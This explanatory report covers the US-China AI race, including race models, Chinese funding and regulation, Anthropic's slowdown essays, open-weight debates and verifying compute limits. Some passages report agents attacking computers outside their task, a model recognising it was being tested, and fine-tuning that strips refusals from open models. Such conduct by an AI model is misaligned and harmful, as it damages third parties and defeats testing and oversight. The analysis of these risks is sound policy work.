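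Chinese investment has also added a team near the front. After DeepSeek released R1, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said DeepSeek might now belong with the companies able to train the most powerful models, which he listed as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and perhaps Meta and xAI (ChinaTalk, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*). In Armstrong's model, extra teams raise the risk because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. If e = 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the model's average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

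Those averages assume that a new team is as likely to be strong as any other. Another Chinese developer a year behind the frontier would make no difference to the leader, which is affected only by rivals it has to deter. State money spread across many companies therefore does little to intensify a race at the frontier. The 156.5 billion yuan that DeepSeek raised in 2026 matters more because it could bring one strong laboratory closer to the leaders.

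The model has no separate variable for the value of winning. It represents a larger prize as higher enmity, because losing a larger prize hurts more. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the winner's advantage its own variable. It models two states that each choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every task. Another variable is the harm from losing control of the AI, which can exceed anything a state gains by winning. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less a state needs to fear catastrophe for pausing to be the better choice.

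For companies, the advantage looks far from total. Moonshot's recurring revenue more than tripled in a few months of 2026 while its models trailed the best American ones, so coming second can pay well. Officials often talk as if the advantage were total. "Nothing else would matter," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a Chinese lead, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

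Hostility comes less from Chinese investment than from the measures each government has taken against the other. State-linked investors hold about 5% of DeepSeek, nearly all of it without votes, and there is no sign that they have made the company more willing to take risks. A Chinese lab that has lost access to American chips and rented data centres has more reason to fear an American victory. This complicates the safety argument for export controls. Suppose the controls lengthen the lead from 0.25 to 0.375 but raise the follower's enmity from 0.5 to 0.75. The leader's safety and the chance of disaster both stay at 0.5.

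The least intuitive result is that knowledge can increase the risk. With two teams, e = 1 and the same range of capabilities, the average chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows either team's capability, and 67% if both teams know both. A leader that sees a rival close behind has a much stronger reason to cut precautions than a team that doesn't know where it stands, which gains little from cutting a few because that will rarely decide who wins. Knowledge lowers the risk only when it shows that the leader is far ahead, by more than 0.5 in this example.

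Chinese labs publish the parameters of many of their best models, so American companies know fairly well how capable their Chinese competitors are. American labs keep their strongest models to themselves for months, so Chinese labs know less about their American competitors. Stock-market listings will reveal more about Chinese companies' money and computing power. Armstrong and colleagues also see a drawback to secrecy, because it makes trust, and therefore agreement, harder to build.

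### The race as a belief

The leader in a race acts on what it believes about its lead and its rival, so a false belief can reduce safety as much as a true one. This is why part of the safety debate is about how people talk about China.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that superintelligence would bring "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2025). On this view, the United States cannot let China build it first. Aschenbrenner also wanted a long lead because it would leave time to slow down for safety near the end, the role D plays in Armstrong's model.

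Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also think superintelligence could give one state dominance, but in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they advise states against trying to achieve it. They argue that a state that saw a rival getting close would sabotage the project by hacking its data centres or, in the extreme case, bombing them. They compare this threat to nuclear deterrence and think it already exists. In Armstrong's terms, sabotage gives the follower a third option besides overtaking the leader and accepting defeat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang still want the United States to compete hard in military and economic uses of AI.

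Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' assumptions for the sake of argument and reach the opposite conclusion. They reason that superintelligence would be decisive only if it arrived suddenly, because rivals could match or disrupt gradual progress. But developers are also most likely to lose control during a sudden jump. Superintelligence would also have to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent, so a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack before the project was complete. And if the United States won and kept control, the few people in charge of the system could become too powerful for a democracy to restrain.

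Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, and races only out of fear that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues find that either situation is possible. When the two states are nearly level and fear each other more than they fear losing control of AI, both race. As the fear of losing control grows, a mutual pause can become stable if they trust each other enough, and if that fear is strong enough, the pause becomes stable even without trust.

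These conclusions apply best to a government that sets out to build superintelligence for military reasons. They apply less well to companies improving commercial products step by step, which is what Chinese investment mostly pays for. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out from civilian AI, but Alibaba pursues superintelligence with the same cloud business that serves its ordinary customers. If the analysts who doubt that Beijing is racing to AGI are right, an American government that acted on Aschenbrenner's argument might push China into a race it had not entered.

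In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race can do harm even where there is no race, because it encourages developers to cut corners and makes cooperation look naive. They added that such talk can also start a real race. Their warning is hard to test, because race talk and real competition have grown together. The weaker claim, that people use the race to resist regulation, has plenty of support. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists the Trump administration among critics of regulation who cite the risk of losing ground to competitors, and suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed worse.

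Chinese investment plans are easy to cite in arguments against pausing AI development. In October 2025, prominent researchers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed it would be safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that a halt by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". According to Roussel and colleagues, the institute cited Alibaba's roadmap to superintelligence and its investment of more than $53 billion (371 billion yuan). They say Alibaba announced these plans shortly after the call for a ban. But Alibaba had pledged the money in February 2025, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, had named superintelligence as the final goal in September. Both came before the proposed ban, so they do not show what China would do if the United States stopped.

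Headline sums for state funds are similarly misleading. Treating the national venture capital fund's one trillion yuan target as a measure of Beijing's determination makes the race look fiercer than the spending supports.

Anthropic's warnings about China have drawn criticism too. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's view to religious doctrine. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in a frontier model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh those factors, there is little reason to assume the United States will still control it.

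### China as a reason not to slow down

Anthropic is a useful case because it worries about both AI risk and China, and its position changed quickly in 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from the start of the year, Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going if companies in democratic countries stopped. In May Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028, one with democracies far ahead and one with the Chinese Communist Party close behind, and urged Washington to tighten chip controls and disrupt distillation.

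By July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The letter, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which asks only for the means to slow down later.

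Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed first placing outside evaluators inside each company, then agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

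The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him. President Trump did not. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland the next day. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he worried about giving up America's edge and thought that winning would itself help to deal with the risks. On social media he wrote that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres, according to Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'*

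Other opponents of Amodei made arguments that did not depend on China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, considers the risks overblown. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suspected Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals, and told the companies to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission to be careful, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Sacks's challenge is fair for a company that is far ahead, but in Armstrong's model, a company with a rival close behind can be careful on its own only as far as its lead allows.

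Trump and Amodei both assume the United States is ahead. Trump wants to protect that lead by going fast, while Amodei thinks the country can use some of it to slow down. Much of Amodei's plan still depends on holding China back with chip controls. The New Indian Express places his essay in the situation Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, where the leader pauses and the follower races. The article argues that the follower stops racing when it fears catastrophe more, regardless of its chip supply. That underrates the controls, since a longer lead also gives the leader more time to be careful, but they don't make Beijing more afraid of losing control of AI.

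Chinese state media took the essay as an attack, with Global Times describing it as an attempt "to curb China's AI development" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The Chinese Foreign Ministry called for open and inclusive AI. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh would have expected this reaction, because the proposal joined a safety measure to a plan for staying ahead of China, which gave Beijing an easy reason to ignore the safety measure.

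### Testing the argument on a six-week delay

Anthropic has since slowed down a little on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve alignment, or making the model act as people intend. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a passage reprinted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). By his account, the leading American companies usually stay within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds six to 12 months.

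Amodei still opposed a full pause. "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," he wrote, as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He also cited AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei does not say whether he would want a pause if every country joined. Without that answer, we can't tell how much of his opposition depends on China.

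The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5–7% of its length (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can continue their research during the delay, testing ideas on a smaller scale and using existing models to speed up the work.

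The group wants a much longer pause, so a small estimate helps its case. Lifland says the model probably underestimates the delay slightly, but even twice the figure would be less than a week. The estimate covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive, and Anthropic might also use the time to make the next model safer. The company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety, security and related work and has dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

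Amodei's "very substantial" and Lifland's two to three days can both be right. Anthropic can lose customers if a model comes out six weeks late, while the research that leads to dangerous capabilities barely slows. Neither estimate makes China a good reason to object, because a few days are at most 2% of a lead of six to 12 months.

Stronger measures would use up more of the lead. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. If Chinese labs did not slow down, that would use up between a third and two-thirds of the lead Amodei describes. They would probably slow down somewhat, because a slower leader would give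 them less to build on. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down considerably without losing its lead or needing an agreement with China.

China becomes a serious obstacle only if safety takes years. Lifland thinks it does, so he thinks very low risk probably requires international coordination. Armstrong's model shows how much this matters, under two generous assumptions. The first is that the year or two Amodei asks for would be enough for complete safety, and the second is that Lifland's "many years" means five. A lead of six to 12 months then gives a D of 0.25 to 1 on Amodei's figures and 0.1 to 0.2 on Lifland's. With e = 1, the leader's chance of causing a disaster is at most 75% in the first case and at least 80% in the second. Neither man has made these estimates, but they show that people can disagree about China because they disagree about how hard safety is.

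Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing. So even advocates of a pause accept that having a rival limits how cautious a country can be. They disagree with Amodei about when to test whether the rival will stop.

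Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay was much of a sacrifice. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing to sell shares. It also released new models on schedule that autumn. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of whether investors saw the delay as costly.

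### Rivals at home

Amodei's figures put Anthropic's American rivals closer to it than its Chinese ones. In Armstrong's model, if enmity is equal among all the rivals, the American ones limit Anthropic's safety, so Chinese investment makes no difference unless it brings a Chinese lab closer than they are. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that each week a company holds back, a rival can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers, so nobody wants to be the first to slow down.

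OpenAI has put this reasoning in writing. In 2025 it changed its safety rules to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In 2026 it paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers later told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, partly because the model often recognised that it was being tested, but OpenAI still released it.

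Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei thought this had probably used up much of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches. These cases fit the race model fairly well, since a company with a short lead uses some of it for precautions and moves on before the lead is gone. They also show that a leader will sometimes slow down without any agreement, contrary to the simple picture of a race to the bottom.

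American companies could ease the pressure on one another by agreeing on limits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits of their own within hours of Amodei's second essay. But competitors that agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, so Amodei wants the government to support such agreements. The US president has rejected a slowdown because of China, so the argument about China helps to prolong a race among American companies that China did not start.

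The evidence on rivalry among Chinese labs is thinner, but it points the same way. ChinaTalk finds signs that they rush models out, while Anthropic and OpenAI often hold theirs for months. One reason may be that a follower's model loses its value quickly. Another is financial pressure. Zhipu's shares plunged when Moonshot released Kimi K3, and MiniMax's jumped when it released a new model of its own. A developer with falling prices, a bond to repay or a listing to prepare has good reason to release its next model early, whatever American labs are doing.

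State money probably adds to this rivalry by keeping more developers in business, since several cities want a leading AI company of their own. It may also have made some labs less hurried. Zhipu and StepFun had state investors before they had much revenue, which gave them time that a start-up dependent on frequent private funding rounds would not have had. DeepSeek has the most freedom to wait, though mainly because of the terms its founder set for investors. But rivals can still hire away its researchers, and holding back a strong model for safety would make them harder to keep.

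## What do Chinese authorities and labs do about risk, and can the two countries agree on limits?

Rivals, investors and rising costs all push Chinese developers to release models early, so any long delay for safety would probably have to come from the government. Beijing has binding rules on what chatbots may tell the public, but it has issued mostly advice on the most serious dangers, such as AI that helps people make weapons or that people can no longer control. The Trump administration held its first official talks about AI with China in 2026, but the two governments have not agreed on any limits on what either may build.

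### The official framework

TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, published the first version of the country's main official text on AI risk, *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*, in 2024. The committee answers to the Cyberspace Administration. It published a second version in September 2025 with the national computer emergency response centre. Experts from laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, contributed, as Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*.

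The second version goes much further on catastrophic risks. It warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advises developers to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. It also calls for people to make the final decision at critical stages of an AI system's operation, and for "circuit breakers" and a one-click shutdown in extreme situations. Regulators are supposed to grade each system by how intelligent it is, what it does and how widely people use it.

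Some Chinese experts see this as a real change. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap", according to China Daily (2025), though his commentary appeared on the regulator's website. But a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could escape human control and ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI. That ranking is consistent with the evidence that senior officials do not expect AGI in the next few years.

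Sheehan and Singer think the framework is aimed mainly at Chinese regulators and companies. TC260 released it during a domestic cybersecurity week and had drafted a list of standards to implement the first version within four months. Sheehan and Singer also conclude that Beijing still gives development more weight than risk.

### Which rules bind

| Text | Status | Bearing on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
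| Rules for public chatbots (2023) | Binding | Review before launch, mainly of content |
| Standards for labelling AI-generated content | Binding | None directly |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | In the law, but no new duties for developers | Promises better monitoring of risks |
| Registration of some models before release abroad (October 2026) | Binding | Gives officials advance notice |
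| Export ban on AI that writes code for serious cyberattacks | Draft | Would restrict dangerous open models |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | Advice | Weapons, loss of control, open models |

Sheehan and Singer describe control of political content as the main motive for the binding rules, and privacy, discrimination and jobs as lesser ones. Even the Cybersecurity Law's new article on AI mostly signals support for both development and safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The advice could still become binding. Ten days after the second framework appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards faster than the United States does.

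The new five-year plan calls for "trigger-based regulation". Angela Huyue Zhang, writing in DigiChina's forum, explains that regulators let a technology spread, then step in quickly once a concrete risk appears. She credits this tolerance with helping China's internet industry grow, but notes that sudden interventions, as in the technology crackdown, can frighten investors.

Officials seem to have followed this approach with OpenClaw, an AI agent that became popular in China. The government reacted quickly, but with more advice. The emergency response centre and the Ministry of State Security warned users about the software, and the ministry's "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" drew more than a million views on one social network. TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing it, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

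Waiting for harm before acting works best when the first harm is small and officials can remove its cause. They can order a company to switch off a chatbot, but they cannot withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. An AI system able to resist its operators also might not cause a small accident first. Advance registration helps with the problem of downloaded models, provided that officials test the registered models.

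The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's nearest counterpart to the British and American testing institutes. According to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*, it hosted the first full session on safety at the World AI Conference in 2025, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about weapons. Companies also repeated an earlier set of safety commitments under the association's name. The newsletter Geopolitechs expected the world organisation that China launched in July 2026 to replace the association as the country's main AI safety body.

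### What the labs do

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* compares the safety practices of nine companies, three of them Chinese. Seven outside reviewers graded them on 37 indicators in six areas, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). DeepSeek failed, while Alibaba's cloud division and Zhipu passed. Of the five American companies, only Elon Musk's xAI failed. The French company Mistral also failed and scored lowest. Every company did worst on existential safety, which concerns AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

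One failure among three Chinese companies and one among five American ones is too little evidence to rank the countries. The reviewers also relied largely on public documents, so a company that tests its models carefully but publishes nothing gets a poor grade. The institute sent each company a survey to fill such gaps, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer. The index also omits Moonshot, which made the strongest Chinese models of the second half of 2026.

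At a summit in Seoul in 2024, developers from several countries promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. A year later, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that none of the Chinese signatories had done so, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy. DeepSeek was missing from the second round of China's domestic commitments. The best Chinese example is the plan for managing severe risks that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory developed with Concordia AI. The laboratory, which also published the results of its own tests, did this work with public money and has no customers or investors to satisfy.

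Outside tests depend less on what companies choose to publish. The think tank that gave loss of control a low priority also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Kimi K3's safeguards also failed to stop it from attacking a simulated network. In July 2026 Concordia AI launched a new version of its platform for monitoring risks from frontier models and reported that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to *AI Safety in China*.

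Some Chinese companies, such as Zhipu, have become more careful about hacking. But even thorough testing does not guarantee caution. OpenAI, for example, released Astra despite its outside testers' doubts.

Investors could make safety work a condition of funding, but the publicly known terms cover votes, share sales and minimum returns. None requires a test, a safety budget or a delay. Most contracts are private, so some may contain such a clause. The national AI fund can ask for DeepSeek's accounts, which might show what the company spends on safety.

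### The argument over open-weight models

Late in training, a developer teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests by making fairly small changes to parameters that already contain the relevant knowledge. Anyone who has the parameters can remove the refusals by training the model a little further on examples of it complying, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Once the parameters are released, the developer cannot see what people ask the model, ban users or withdraw it. The developer can do all three with a closed model, because it runs on the developer's own servers.

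China's second framework accepts part of this argument. It warns that open models make it easier for criminals to build malicious ones, and that a flaw in a popular model can spread to every product built on it. It proposes stronger assessment of how such flaws spread, a remedy Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. The framework's one-click shutdown also can't stop open models running on machines that neither the company nor the government controls.

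Open models also have safety benefits. Researchers can test them without the developer's permission, look for hidden behaviour in the parameters, and be sure that the model they tested is the one people are using, whereas a company can change a closed model overnight. Open models also give more people access to AI. A hospital in Kenya can run Qwen on its own computers without sending patients' records abroad, and no foreign government can cut off its access. People who fear that a few companies or states will control powerful AI count this wider access as a safety benefit.

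The added danger from an open release depends on what attackers could already do. In cybersecurity, the best Chinese open models trail the closed leaders by about four to seven months. Even this short delay helps a lot, because companies can use the stronger models to find and fix flaws in their software first. A few months would help much less against a model that could guide someone through making a virus, because weaknesses in the human body can't be fixed the way software flaws can. The case for withholding parameters is therefore stronger for biology than for hacking.

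Two precautions could reduce the risk without ending open release. Developers can remove dangerous material before training, as the framework advises, so that anyone trying to misuse the model has to supply the missing knowledge as well as undo the refusals. They can also offer a model on their own servers first and publish the parameters once testers have had time to study it. Moonshot waited about 12 days with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a short time for a serious examination. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute notes in DigiChina's forum that the American and Chinese governments both favour open models despite the risks, so neither is likely to press the other for longer delays.

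### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Their officials discussed AI and trade in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

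The two governments' accounts of the visit match on substance but use different terms for the technology. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) uses "AI" throughout. The White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), calls the technology "super intelligence" and says both leaders agreed to use that term.

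An incident channel could be useful even if the governments agree on nothing else. OpenAI's agents have already attacked computers unrelated to their task. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack, and a quick warning from Washington could prevent retaliation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expects the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

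The channel needs someone at each end who can judge a report and act on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts at least nine American bodies that help govern frontier AI, none of them clearly responsible for model evaluation or for talks with foreign governments about risk. It finds that responsibility is similarly divided among China's ministries, security agencies and armed forces.

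Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which lists no agreement on the subject. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump spoke in Shenzhen against global rules that could constrain the technology.

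A day later in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super", but he gave no details or date (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). His tone had still changed since September, when he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (The Korea Times, *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi*, 2026).

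In the most specific account of the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend a 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's account does not mention the agreement, so for now the only source for it is the American side. The agreement also would not limit the training or release of commercial models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

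Wider agreements have not bound the two countries either. On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". Neither China nor the United States signed, The Next Web reported. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. Xi, who supports international cooperation, is closer to that proposal than Trump, who opposes global rules, but endorsing a framework commits a government to little until inspections begin.

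### What a verifiable limit would need

Each government will limit its AI development only if it can check that the other is doing the same. An agreement therefore needs to limit something inspectors can measure. The usual proposal is the compute used to train a model, because large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Each country would declare its chips and where they are. Inspectors would visit data centres to check the list, then examine power use, network traffic and records to see how the chips had been used.

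The size of the limit determines how thorough the inspectors must be. The figures below assume that an H100 reaches 40% of its peak speed and draws 1.5 kilowatts, and that China has compute equal to 6 million H100s, the total implied by ChinaTalk's estimates.

| Largest run allowed, operations | H100s needed to exceed it in a year | Power, megawatts | Share of China's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 7,900 | 12 | 0.13% |
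| 10^27 | 79,000 | 120 | 1.3% |
| 10^28 | 790,000 | 1,200 | 13% |

To rule out a secret training run above 10^26 operations, the threshold at which China's draft export rules would apply, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.8% of the country's chips. A limit a hundred times higher would be much easier to check, because a cluster that draws as much power as a large city district is hard to hide, but the higher limit would allow much more capable models. Any fixed limit also weakens over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute.

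Washington already collects some of the information that a mutual limit would require. Its November rule requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, and senators have proposed that the Commerce Department track AI chips, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). These measures are meant to keep chips from China, and Beijing, which has already cited security concerns about Nvidia's chips, would be unlikely to accept American tracking as neutral. A mutual limit would also need Chinese inspectors in Tennessee and Texas, and American companies would fear for their trade secrets.

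State ownership would make it easier for Beijing to enforce limits on AI, though it would also make compliance harder to prove. The state owns the grid and the phone companies, so officials could find a hidden cluster from its electricity bills and order it closed. But an American inspector would have little reason to trust records kept by companies that answer to the Chinese government. Private and foreign shareholders make verification a little easier. Moonshot and DeepSeek will have to publish audited accounts if they go public, and a developer that spent billions of yuan on undeclared chips would have to hide them from its auditors as well as from inspectors.

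Chinese-made chips raise a similar difficulty, because American officials can estimate how many Nvidia chips exist from the company's sales but have only rough estimates of Huawei's output. If Huawei left a tenth of its planned 2026 production off a declaration, the missing chips could complete nearly five training runs of 10^26 operations in a year. Each restriction on Nvidia sales pushes Chinese developers towards chips that American officials cannot count. But few factories in China can make advanced chips, so inspectors stationed at them could count new chips before they went to hundreds of data centres.

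Chips smuggled into China may be the hardest to count because their owners would have to admit to having them. SemiAnalysis's estimate implies there are about a million, enough for more than a hundred 10^26-operation training runs a year. A credible inventory would probably require Washington to promise not to punish the owners or their suppliers.
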